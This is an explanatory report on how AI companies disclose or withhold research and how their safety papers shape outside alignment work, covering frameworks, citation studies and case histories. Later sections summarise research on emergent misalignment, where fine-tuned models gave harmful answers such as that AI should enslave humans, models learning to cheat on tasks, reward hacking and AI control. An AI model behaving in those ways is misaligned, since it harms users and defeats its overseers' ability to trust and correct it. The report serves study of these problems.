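Blocking patents is an unlikely motive for most of the manuscripts, because American law doesn't allow patents on mathematical theorems. It is a little more plausible for the algorithms that OpenAI published the same day, since a company might try to patent a machine that uses one. These algorithms multiply numbers and compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. But Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the savings in computing steps were very slight, so there was probably little commercial value to protect.

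Two months later OpenAI and Anthropic withheld mathematical results. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms, gave no methods, and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

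Preventing misuse is the documented motive here, and Anthropic's earlier conduct supports that explanation. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that nobody had yet deployed. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Anthropic had much the same commercial reasons to publish or withhold in both cases, but the later weaknesses affected systems in use, so publishing them could have helped criminals.

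The decision may not have been entirely voluntary. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team. The companies did not announce a pause.

The joint statement could still improve the companies' reputations. It told the public that their unreleased models could do important new work in cryptography, even though outsiders couldn't check the details. A company can withhold a method because publishing it could cause harm, and still benefit from announcing that it has the method.

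### Protocols as standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a clearer case of standard-setting than any research paper. Anthropic published it in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside data and software. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the company said it wanted to replace many separate connections with a single standard.

Suppose five AI models each need to work with 100 software tools. Without a shared protocol, developers have to build 500 connections. With a shared protocol, they add support once to each model and each tool, which takes 105 implementations. The protocol also has network effects, because each new tool becomes available to every model, and each new model gives tool makers another reason to support the protocol.

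OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in April. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects. Sun had abandoned a similar attempt with Java after disputes over control. By giving up formal control about a year after releasing MCP, Anthropic gave competitors less reason to fear that it would change the rules to favour its own products.

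Anthropic also gave up little revenue. Customers probably wouldn't have paid much for MCP itself. They pay for Anthropic's Claude models, which become more useful as they connect to more tools. Rivals' models benefit too, so MCP may have enlarged the market without improving Anthropic's share of it. Anthropic's wish to create a standard is documented, while its expectation of selling more access to Claude is an easy inference.

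### Open weights as standards

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, can run the model and adapt it without the developer's help. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explained in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* why the company gave away the weights of its Llama models.

Zuckerberg was unusually direct about how releasing Llama openly would help Meta. He did not want the company to depend on a competitor's closed technology, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. He expected outside developers to build better tools for Llama if it was open, and he noted that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. He also pointed to Meta's published server designs, which suppliers had adopted as a standard, saving the company billions of dollars.

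This is a documented standard-setting motive, and it follows the same logic as the computer maker's decision to give away its design and profit from chips. Meta gave away the model but kept its social networks and advertising business. Its licence also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so its largest competitors couldn't use the model freely.

Meta has since become less committed to openness. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly, citing safety risks. In April 2026, Meta launched its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights. Safety is the documented reason for the caution, but Meta's commercial position had also changed. Chinese developers were releasing strong open models, so Llama was less likely to become the standard, and Meta had less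 to gain by giving its work away.

Chinese companies differ on whether to publish their models' weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. By early December it led the open-weight models on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Alibaba, which has published many models in its Qwen series, launched Qwen4-Max in November without the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

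Alibaba's approach looks like selective revealing. Its free models attract developers, who may then pay for the strongest model or for Alibaba's cloud computing. Moonshot had only 12 days before others could run its model, which is a short head start unless customers value Moonshot's own service.

Standard-setting is probably a weaker reason to publish weights than to publish a protocol. A protocol is useful only if others support it, but a company can use an open model even if no one else does. It can also often switch to another model without rebuilding its software. Open models still have some network effect, because popular ones attract more tools and adapted versions.

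Recruitment is also a documented motive. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described open-source work as more cultural than commercial. He said researchers take pride in having others follow their work and that openness helps a company attract them. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model six months later, under a licence that allows almost any use.

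### From company policies to law

In September 2023 Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which called for stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous capabilities. For example, if tests showed that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company would need better security and stricter limits on misuse before releasing it.

Anthropic wanted others to copy the approach, and few other motives in this field are as clearly documented. That November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told governments at the Bletchley Park AI summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it. When Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, it wrote that it had hoped the original would lead other companies to adopt similar policies and would inform new laws.

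Other companies and governments then adopted similar frameworks:

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its *Preparedness Framework* |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own |
| July 2025 | The European Union publishes a voluntary code of practice that asks developers of the most advanced models to write and follow a safety framework |
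| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow one |

This order doesn't prove that Anthropic's policy caused the rest. The evaluator now called METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been responding to the same researchers and officials as Anthropic. But Anthropic's published policy gave both companies something to copy, and gave lawmakers evidence that companies could work under such rules.

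A company can gain when its practice becomes law. Suppose a lab spends $20 million a year on safety testing that its rivals skip. If a law makes the rivals do the same testing, the lab no longer has a cost disadvantage. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that leading labs already followed. It also warned that competition might otherwise lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic therefore openly wanted its rivals held to similar rules, though it presented this as a way to protect the public rather than its profits.

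A more cynical explanation is that large labs want rules that small competitors can't afford. SB 53 offers little support for this. Its main requirements apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes most start-ups. Not every large company welcomed the new rules, either. Meta refused to sign the European code.

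Companies still have considerable control over the content. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk and how it will respond, but the developer chooses most of the thresholds. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic had committed to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready, regardless of what competitors did, but it dropped that commitment in its 2026 revision.

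## How much of the most-cited AI safety research comes from AI companies?

AI companies write fewer safety papers than universities, but other researchers cite the companies' papers more. Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) wrote 795 of them, and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) wrote 383. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

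For these citation totals, Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets half the credit for the paper and half its citations. By this method, companies wrote 255 safety papers and universities wrote 438.

### Who wrote the most-cited papers?

Strauss and colleagues don't report what share of the most-cited safety papers came from companies. Their closest figure covers all 9,439 generative AI papers in the study, including the safety papers. After adjusting for topic, they found that a company paper's odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

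That top 1% is about 94 papers. If the ratio was the same for every topic, companies wrote about 59 of them, or 62%, compared with 27% of the whole sample. The share for safety papers alone could be higher or lower.

The best-known papers in alignment research come mostly from companies. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of influential alignment papers, starts from four "seed" papers with more than 1,000 citations each. All four came from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. The researchers chose them partly by their own judgement, so the list is not a ranking.

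The most often quoted averages cover all generative AI research, not just safety. The table divides credit for papers and citations by share of authors.

| All generative AI research, January 2020 to March 2025 | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google) | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
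| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| **Five companies** | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| **Six universities** | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier work that found a similar gap, with AI papers involving companies drawing significantly more citations than purely academic ones.

But the gap varies by company. Microsoft's average of 32 is barely above the University of Washington's 30. *AI safety*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, gives figures for safety articles alone from 2019 to 2024. Microsoft averages about 305 citations per article there, close to Berkeley (295) and MIT (287) and well below Washington (429). The companies' lead in citations therefore seems to come from a few labs rather than from companies in general.

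### What companies and universities write about

Companies concentrate their safety research on alignment and pre-release testing, and their papers on these topics receive most of the citations to their safety work. Universities do most of the research on bias, such as whether a model treats people differently by race or gender. Strauss and colleagues find that companies' attention to bias has declined.

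They also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to risks that appear once people use a model. Companies wrote few papers in most of these areas, but some of those papers drew many citations.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Citations to university papers | Citations to company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 880 | 1,239 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1,385 | 548 |
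| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1,737 | 1,748 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 282 | 971 |
| Influence on users, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 198 | 581 |

Companies write about one in seven papers on medicine, but their nine papers drew more citations than 53 university papers. Citation counts alone could therefore overstate how much of the research in this area companies do.

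Companies' safety papers cover risks that arise after release less often than universities' do, but the gap is smaller than the summary of the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025) suggests. The summary says that 96% of companies' safety research deals only with concerns that arise before release. But the remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not of their safety papers. The study also gives the percentage of papers in each risk area that concern safety. If those percentages are the same for companies and universities, about 12% of the companies' safety papers covered risks that arise after release, compared with about 19% of the universities'.

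An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), gives more detail on Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It covers papers they published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper was included if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, and if it could help make AI less likely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse.

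Of the 80 papers, 31 were about better ways to train models with human feedback, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings in terms people can understand. Ten dealt with how models behave on unusual inputs, and nine with tests for dangerous capabilities. Only one studied model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, so they can test safety methods on them. None was mainly about risks from AI systems interacting with each other, or about limiting the harm from a model that its developer can't trust.

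Training with human feedback, the topic the labs published on most, was also commercially useful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little extra incentive to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or systems that are safe by design. They thought progress on these might be slow without outside money or effort. Their figures describe the labs as of mid-2024 and exclude anything the labs kept secret or released in a form other than a paper.

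In both studies, companies concentrate on a few topics, but the studies are not independent because Strauss and colleagues took some of the Anthropic and OpenAI papers they analyzed from Delaney and colleagues' dataset.

Few newer counts exist. The peer-reviewed version of the study by Strauss and colleagues came out in 2026 but uses the same papers, none later than March 2025. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examines the output of three labs and concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from what it published around 2023. But the analysis relies on blog posts and weights them equally, so a short note counts as much as a year's research.

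### How reliable are the counts?

Strauss and colleagues used software for much of the sorting. They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "testing" and "trust", which removed about half of the papers. They then used an OpenAI language model to reject about two thirds of the rest and put each remaining paper into one of eight categories. They give three different names for the model, which makes the sorting harder to reproduce.

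The companies' concentration on alignment may also partly reflect how broadly the study defined that category. It included work on making models functional and helpful as well as harmless, and each paper could go into only one category. The study put several papers on models that flatter their users under alignment, although it had a separate category for such behaviour in released products.

The study's totals add up, although one label is confusing. The row labelled "All Generative AI" lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers, or 8,261 in total, which is 1,178 fewer than the stated 9,439. The study counts exactly 1,178 safety papers, so the row must leave them out.

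The choice of institutions matters more, because six prominent American universities can't represent academic research worldwide and the study leaves out independent non-profit groups. The Emerging Technology Observatory credits the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 83 safety articles, only ten fewer than Stanford. Including every university would lower the companies' share of papers and citations, though individual labs might still rank above individual universities.

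Other limitations of the data make the companies look less influential than they are. Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from Meta's website. They also counted research blog posts by Anthropic and OpenAI, which probably attract fewer citations than papers and so lower those companies' averages.

The largest known gap in the study's citation data is for one of the four seed papers, OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. The paper has about 13,000 citations, but the study includes only an earlier version with no citations recorded. Adding the missing citations would raise OpenAI's average for all generative AI papers from 278 to about 480, and the five companies' average from 78 to 87. It would also put OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic in safety citations.

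That paper has more citations than all 607 of MIT's generative AI papers in the study, which span five years and have 12,276 citations in total. Because a single paper can be cited so often, the average is a poor guide to how often a typical paper is cited.

### Papers funded by technology companies

Companies also fund research by university scientists. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. The study covers AI research in general and ends before ChatGPT's release changed the industry, so it is only indirect evidence about safety research.

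| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | h-index | h-index divided by papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

In the study's headline result, shown in the last column, 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the threshold for high impact was lower for industry-funded papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so an industry-funded paper needed about 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed about 893. Median citations are a fairer comparison, and the median for industry-funded papers is still about twice that for publicly funded ones.

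Funding type explains little of the difference in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

They also describe industry-funded research as more insular and more focused on recent work. Industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own group even more. The work that industry-funded papers cited was 4.79 years old on average, only about seven weeks newer than the 4.92-year average for publicly funded papers.

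A paper's funding also doesn't show who wrote it. A university paper with a Google grant counts as industry-funded, while a paper by Google's own staff may count as unfunded if it doesn't list a funder.

### What a citation measures

A citation doesn't show why one paper refers to another. Researchers may cite a paper because they use its methods, want to improve on it or think it is wrong. Gnewuch and colleagues give the example of Meta's paper on PyTorch, a software library for building AI models. Scientists may cite it in research on almost any subject.

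The same problem affects OpenAI's paper on following instructions. Some researchers who cite it are working on alignment, but others may only want a more useful chatbot. Delaney and colleagues point out that no clear boundary separates research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable.

Citations can also reflect a company's staff and resources. A company that hires a well-known professor gains a researcher whose work is already widely read. A company that owns a leading model will be cited by outsiders who test it, even if they chose their own questions. Citation totals also reflect how openly a company published in the past. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, but its earlier papers still attract citations.

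The AI Disclosures Project nevertheless infers from its citation counts that company labs "now set the agenda". A footnote limits this claim to applied research, because the study doesn't separate applied from fundamental work. Strauss and colleagues also say that universities may develop many of the basic ideas that companies then refine.

A company sets the research agenda by changing what other people study, which citation counts measure poorly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 university papers cite a lab's new test for deception in AI models. Fifty use the test in projects that were already under way, 40 mention it as background, and ten come from groups that would otherwise have studied something else. The lab has 100 citations but changed the direction of only ten papers. Citation counts can also miss influence, because a group may choose a topic in the hope of getting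 a job at the lab and never cite its papers.

Universities still write most of the papers on bias, even though the most-cited labs have focused on alignment and testing. This is some evidence against the labs having a strong influence on what universities study, but it too is weak, because universities might have written even more about bias if the labs had published less.

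## Do the AI companies' safety papers decide what outsiders study as alignment?

People who say that the AI labs decide what counts as alignment research may be making any of three claims:

- Outsiders study the topics that the labs publish on.
- Outsiders adopt the labs' definition of alignment, and treat work that doesn't fit it as part of some other field.
- The labs publish in order to have these effects.

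Any one of these could be true without the others. A university group might take up a lab's topic and still think the lab defines alignment too narrowly. A lab might also accidentally change what outsiders study, but publishing is strategic disclosure only if the lab intends that effect.

Citation counts can't settle any of these claims, although Strauss and colleagues rely on them to conclude that the labs drive AI's research agenda. It is more useful to look at how the labs reach outsiders and who took up an idea first.

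### Alignment research before the labs

The field is older than the companies that now dominate it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI much more capable than people could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, ten years before DeepMind was founded and 21 years before Anthropic was. MIRI's 2014 research agenda was already titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

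Company researchers helped turn these worries into technical problems. In 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five problems for ordinary machine learning research. They included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when checking its work is slow or expensive. Two of the group, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic.

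Strauss and colleagues argue that ideas about existential risk spread from philosophers to the companies and "eventually academia too", through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The dates don't fit this order well. CHAI opened in 2016, less than a year after OpenAI and five years before Anthropic, so its founders can't have learned much about alignment from either company's papers.

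In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues instead describe a single community, rooted in effective altruism and the study of existential risk, whose members work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Members stay connected, and newcomers learn which problems matter, through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues criticise this because such a community can mistake its shared moral convictions for evidence.

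Their account also weakens the case that the labs decide what outsiders study. If lab researchers and outsiders learned what alignment is from the same forums and advisers, they would choose similar topics even if neither group read the other's papers.

### How the labs' ideas reach outsiders

Labs supply much of the field's vocabulary. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, lists seven example topics in its first two categories. Six of them, including constitutional AI and weak-to-strong generalisation, became prominent through papers from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. The seventh, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out a person's goals from their behaviour, came mainly from universities. Labs also adopt terms from outsiders. Anthropic now uses the term "AI control" for an approach developed at Redwood Research,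 a non-profit, that aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to.

Tools probably have a more direct effect, because they change what outsiders can afford to study. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of tools for looking inside the company's Gemma 2 models. They wrote that the cost of training such tools limited research outside industry. Google DeepMind was acting much like the company that halved the cost of working on its own topic and so drew in 30 more university groups. The release also gave outsiders a reason to run their experiments on Google's models.

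Some labs tell outsiders what they would like them to study, which Alexy and colleagues would call issue-spreading. In January 2025 Anthropic's alignment team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks. The team asked which work "AI developers will find useful" and hoped to stimulate more of it. Anthropic said that this was not a list of its own projects, and that it lacked the capacity to invest in many of the directions.

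The list is good evidence that Anthropic wants to influence what outsiders study, but much weaker evidence that it wants to control the definition of alignment. Anthropic called the list a "tasting menu", not a complete account of the field. It also included problems that the labs had neglected, such as the risks when many AI systems interact, on which Delaney and colleagues had found no lab paper. But none of its headings concerns bias, misinformation or users' dependence on chatbots, so a student who used the list as a guide to all of AI safety would get a narrow view of the field.

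Labs also pay for outside research. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for work on the safety of superhuman AI, including $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. The same day, it published its first paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, one of the topics the grants covered. OpenAI had tested whether a strong model, GPT-4, could learn to do a task well from the flawed supervision of a much weaker one, GPT-2. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which began a year later, pays outsiders to work on safety projects for several months with mentors from the company.

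Nobody seems to have measured how such grants change what safety researchers study. The closest evidence is a study, cited by Gnewuch and colleagues, of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals. It found that 59% of the papers had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. A financial tie doesn't show that the company influenced the paper, and some authors may have chosen their subject long before they received the money.

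Students who hope to work at a lab have reason to write papers that its staff will notice, so hiring can affect research before anyone changes jobs. Another study that Gnewuch and colleagues cite found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Outsiders also bring their ideas into the labs when they are hired. Hoagy Cunningham, for example, was the first author of an independent 2023 paper on interpretability and a co-author of Anthropic's main paper on the same method a year later.

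Finally, labs set the terms on which outsiders can examine their unreleased models. Anthropic's terms of October 2026 give METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Strauss and colleagues had complained that academic partnerships often require the company's approval before publication, and OpenAI's terms are looser than that.

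When a lab and outside evaluators agree on the scope of an evaluation, the lab gets some say over which questions the evaluators ask about its newest models. This influence matters most for problems that researchers can't reproduce in older or open models. It directly affects only a few organisations, so it can't explain what most university groups study.

### Sparse autoencoders

Research on sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, can be traced from its beginning, through rapid growth, to one lab's partial withdrawal.

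The tool addresses a problem with reading a model's neurons one at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these patterns, called features. It rewrites the neurons' activity at any moment, x, as a weighted sum:

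x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the pattern for one feature, the matching f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so most f values are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal language. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features.

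Anthropic's researchers suggested this general approach in *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022, but outsiders were the first to publish results with sparse autoencoders on this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, dates their interim report to 13 December 2022, almost ten months before Anthropic's own paper. The full paper followed in September 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) showed that the features they found were easier to interpret than individual neurons. They also needed to edit fewer features than with other methods to change a model's answer predictably.

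Bricken and colleagues published about three weeks later, on 4 October, and credited the outsiders with investigating the method independently in response to *Toy Models*. So Anthropic's earlier paper drew outsiders to the problem, and they then developed the method in parallel with the company. Anthropic did not need its October results to persuade them that the topic was worth studying.

The topic then grew quickly, with help from the labs. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling up sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals, and said that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired the update's format. The team released Gemma Scope later that year. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, credits much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind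 team and mentors many young researchers outside the company. Most of this kind of influence would not show up in citation counts.

In March 2025 the same team published disappointing results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including requests that used unfamiliar tricks to get past a model's safeguards. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. The probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A classifier that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't even fit its training examples. One with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

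The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. The team was openly trying to influence what others worked on, but this doesn't look like a move against rivals. Smith and colleagues published evidence against a method their own team had promoted, and said they still expected it to be useful for some purposes.

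The DeepMind team wrote that its own results were not enough to justify the change, and also cited several parallel studies that had found similar weaknesses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), one of these studies, included both Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers and members of the DeepMind team among its authors. It makes little sense to ask whether outsiders followed DeepMind here, since some of them had helped to produce the evidence that changed the team's mind.

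Some outsiders stopped working on sparse autoencoders. The essay on the "bubble" calls the DeepMind post the apparent turning point, and its author describes meeting people who said the method didn't work. But the essay also reports that another research group abandoned sparse autoencoders for its own theoretical reasons. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists "pragmatic interpretability", which uses simpler tools such as probes on concrete safety problems, as a separate agenda.

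Many others continued this work. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies up to 12 October 2026. The table groups them by year and type of data.

| Studies in the survey | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 12 October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly text | 1 | 18 | 52 | 55 |
| Speech, images or several kinds of data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
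| **Total** | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

The total number of studies rose in 2026, though most of the increase came from work on speech and images. If outsiders had abandoned the method when DeepMind did, the total should have fallen sharply. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a growth curve. They date a study by its final version, so a 2024 preprint that appeared at a 2025 conference counts towards 2025, and some of the later studies probably began before DeepMind's announcement.

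AI research as a whole was also growing fast. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found that the number of papers at five leading conferences rose by more than a third between 2024 and 2025. Studies of sparse autoencoders may therefore have become a smaller share of AI research even as their number rose.

Work in 2026 both supported and criticised the method. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it a core tool and provides a new set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data they had built with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

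Three months after DeepMind's decision, OpenAI used sparse autoencoders in a prominent safety paper, so outsiders had little reason to think the whole industry agreed with DeepMind. OpenAI's paper took up an idea from outside the labs.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, a group from outside the labs, reported an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the finished model, training it further on a small set of examples, to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then began to produce harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

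According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), about 20% of GPT-4o's answers showed the effect, as did about 50% of answers from the later GPT-4.1. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone did not cause the effect.

In its list of research directions, Anthropic had asked for more work on how a model's "persona" affects its behaviour, and the result bears directly on that question. But Anthropic had published the list only a month earlier, which left very little time to plan, run and write up such a study, so the company and the outsiders had probably become interested in similar questions independently.

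OpenAI took up the finding less than four months later. On 18 June 2025 it published *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, which credited the earlier research and kept the outsiders' name for the effect. The accompanying paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect also occurred with other training data and methods, and in models without safety training. OpenAI's researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and traced the change to features that resembled a misaligned character. Fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

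Anthropic followed in November, after outside researchers had shown that a model could become broadly misaligned by learning to cheat on tasks designed for the purpose. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same effect in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training the company uses for its commercial models, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes. Only an AI lab could have run that experiment, but the company was testing an idea from outside researchers.

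Outsiders developed the idea of emergent misalignment without waiting for the labs. *Knowingly Wrong* describes one group that produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Another group found that common remedies can hide the problem: a model passes general tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data. The original work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to the references in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Researchers also argue over how to measure the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that separates different kinds of misalignment, and cites a position paper that calls for stronger evidence in this area.

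The labs were still important to the outsiders' success. Betley and colleagues got their main result by fine-tuning OpenAI's model through its paid service, which the company could have refused to offer. But they also found the effect in open models, which no lab could have stopped them from studying.

The labs' quick response suggests that outsiders also influence companies, though not necessarily as much as companies influence them. Betley and colleagues produced a striking result that other researchers could easily repeat and that was relevant to the safety of products already on sale. The labs might have been much less interested in outside work that was slower, more theoretical or less relevant to those products.

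### The dispute over what counts as alignment

In MIRI's 2014 agenda, alignment meant making sure that a superhuman AI would act in humanity's interests. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, qualities that researchers could test on the chatbots they already had. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a survey by Chalkidis that found that the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude pursue much the same three qualities. The companies have clearly come to share a definition, but outsiders may not share it.

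*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, provides some of the best evidence that many outsiders do not let the companies' papers decide what they study. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed nearly 400 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, such as how to make them reliable and resistant to attack. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk puts off researchers who care about safety but doubt the more extreme predictions. They want a wider conception that includes both existential risk and these practical problems.

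Their review can support either side of the argument. If so many researchers work on safety in a broader sense, the labs' definition has not taken over the universities. But if others don't regard that work as AI safety, the narrower definition has prevailed where jobs, grants and public attention are concerned. The review also leaves out much of what the labs publish on their own websites, so it isn't a fair sample of the field as most newcomers see it.

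A loose definition can cause problems too. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general capability, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including a well-known test of truthfulness, while tests of social bias mostly did not. A lab could improve its score on the strongly correlated benchmarks just by building a more capable model, and present the result as progress on safety.

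Labs would benefit if outsiders accepted such benchmarks, but the labs didn't create most of them. Researchers at Berkeley and Oxford led the work on several of the benchmarks that tracked capability. University researchers apparently can blur the line between safety and capability without a company's influence.

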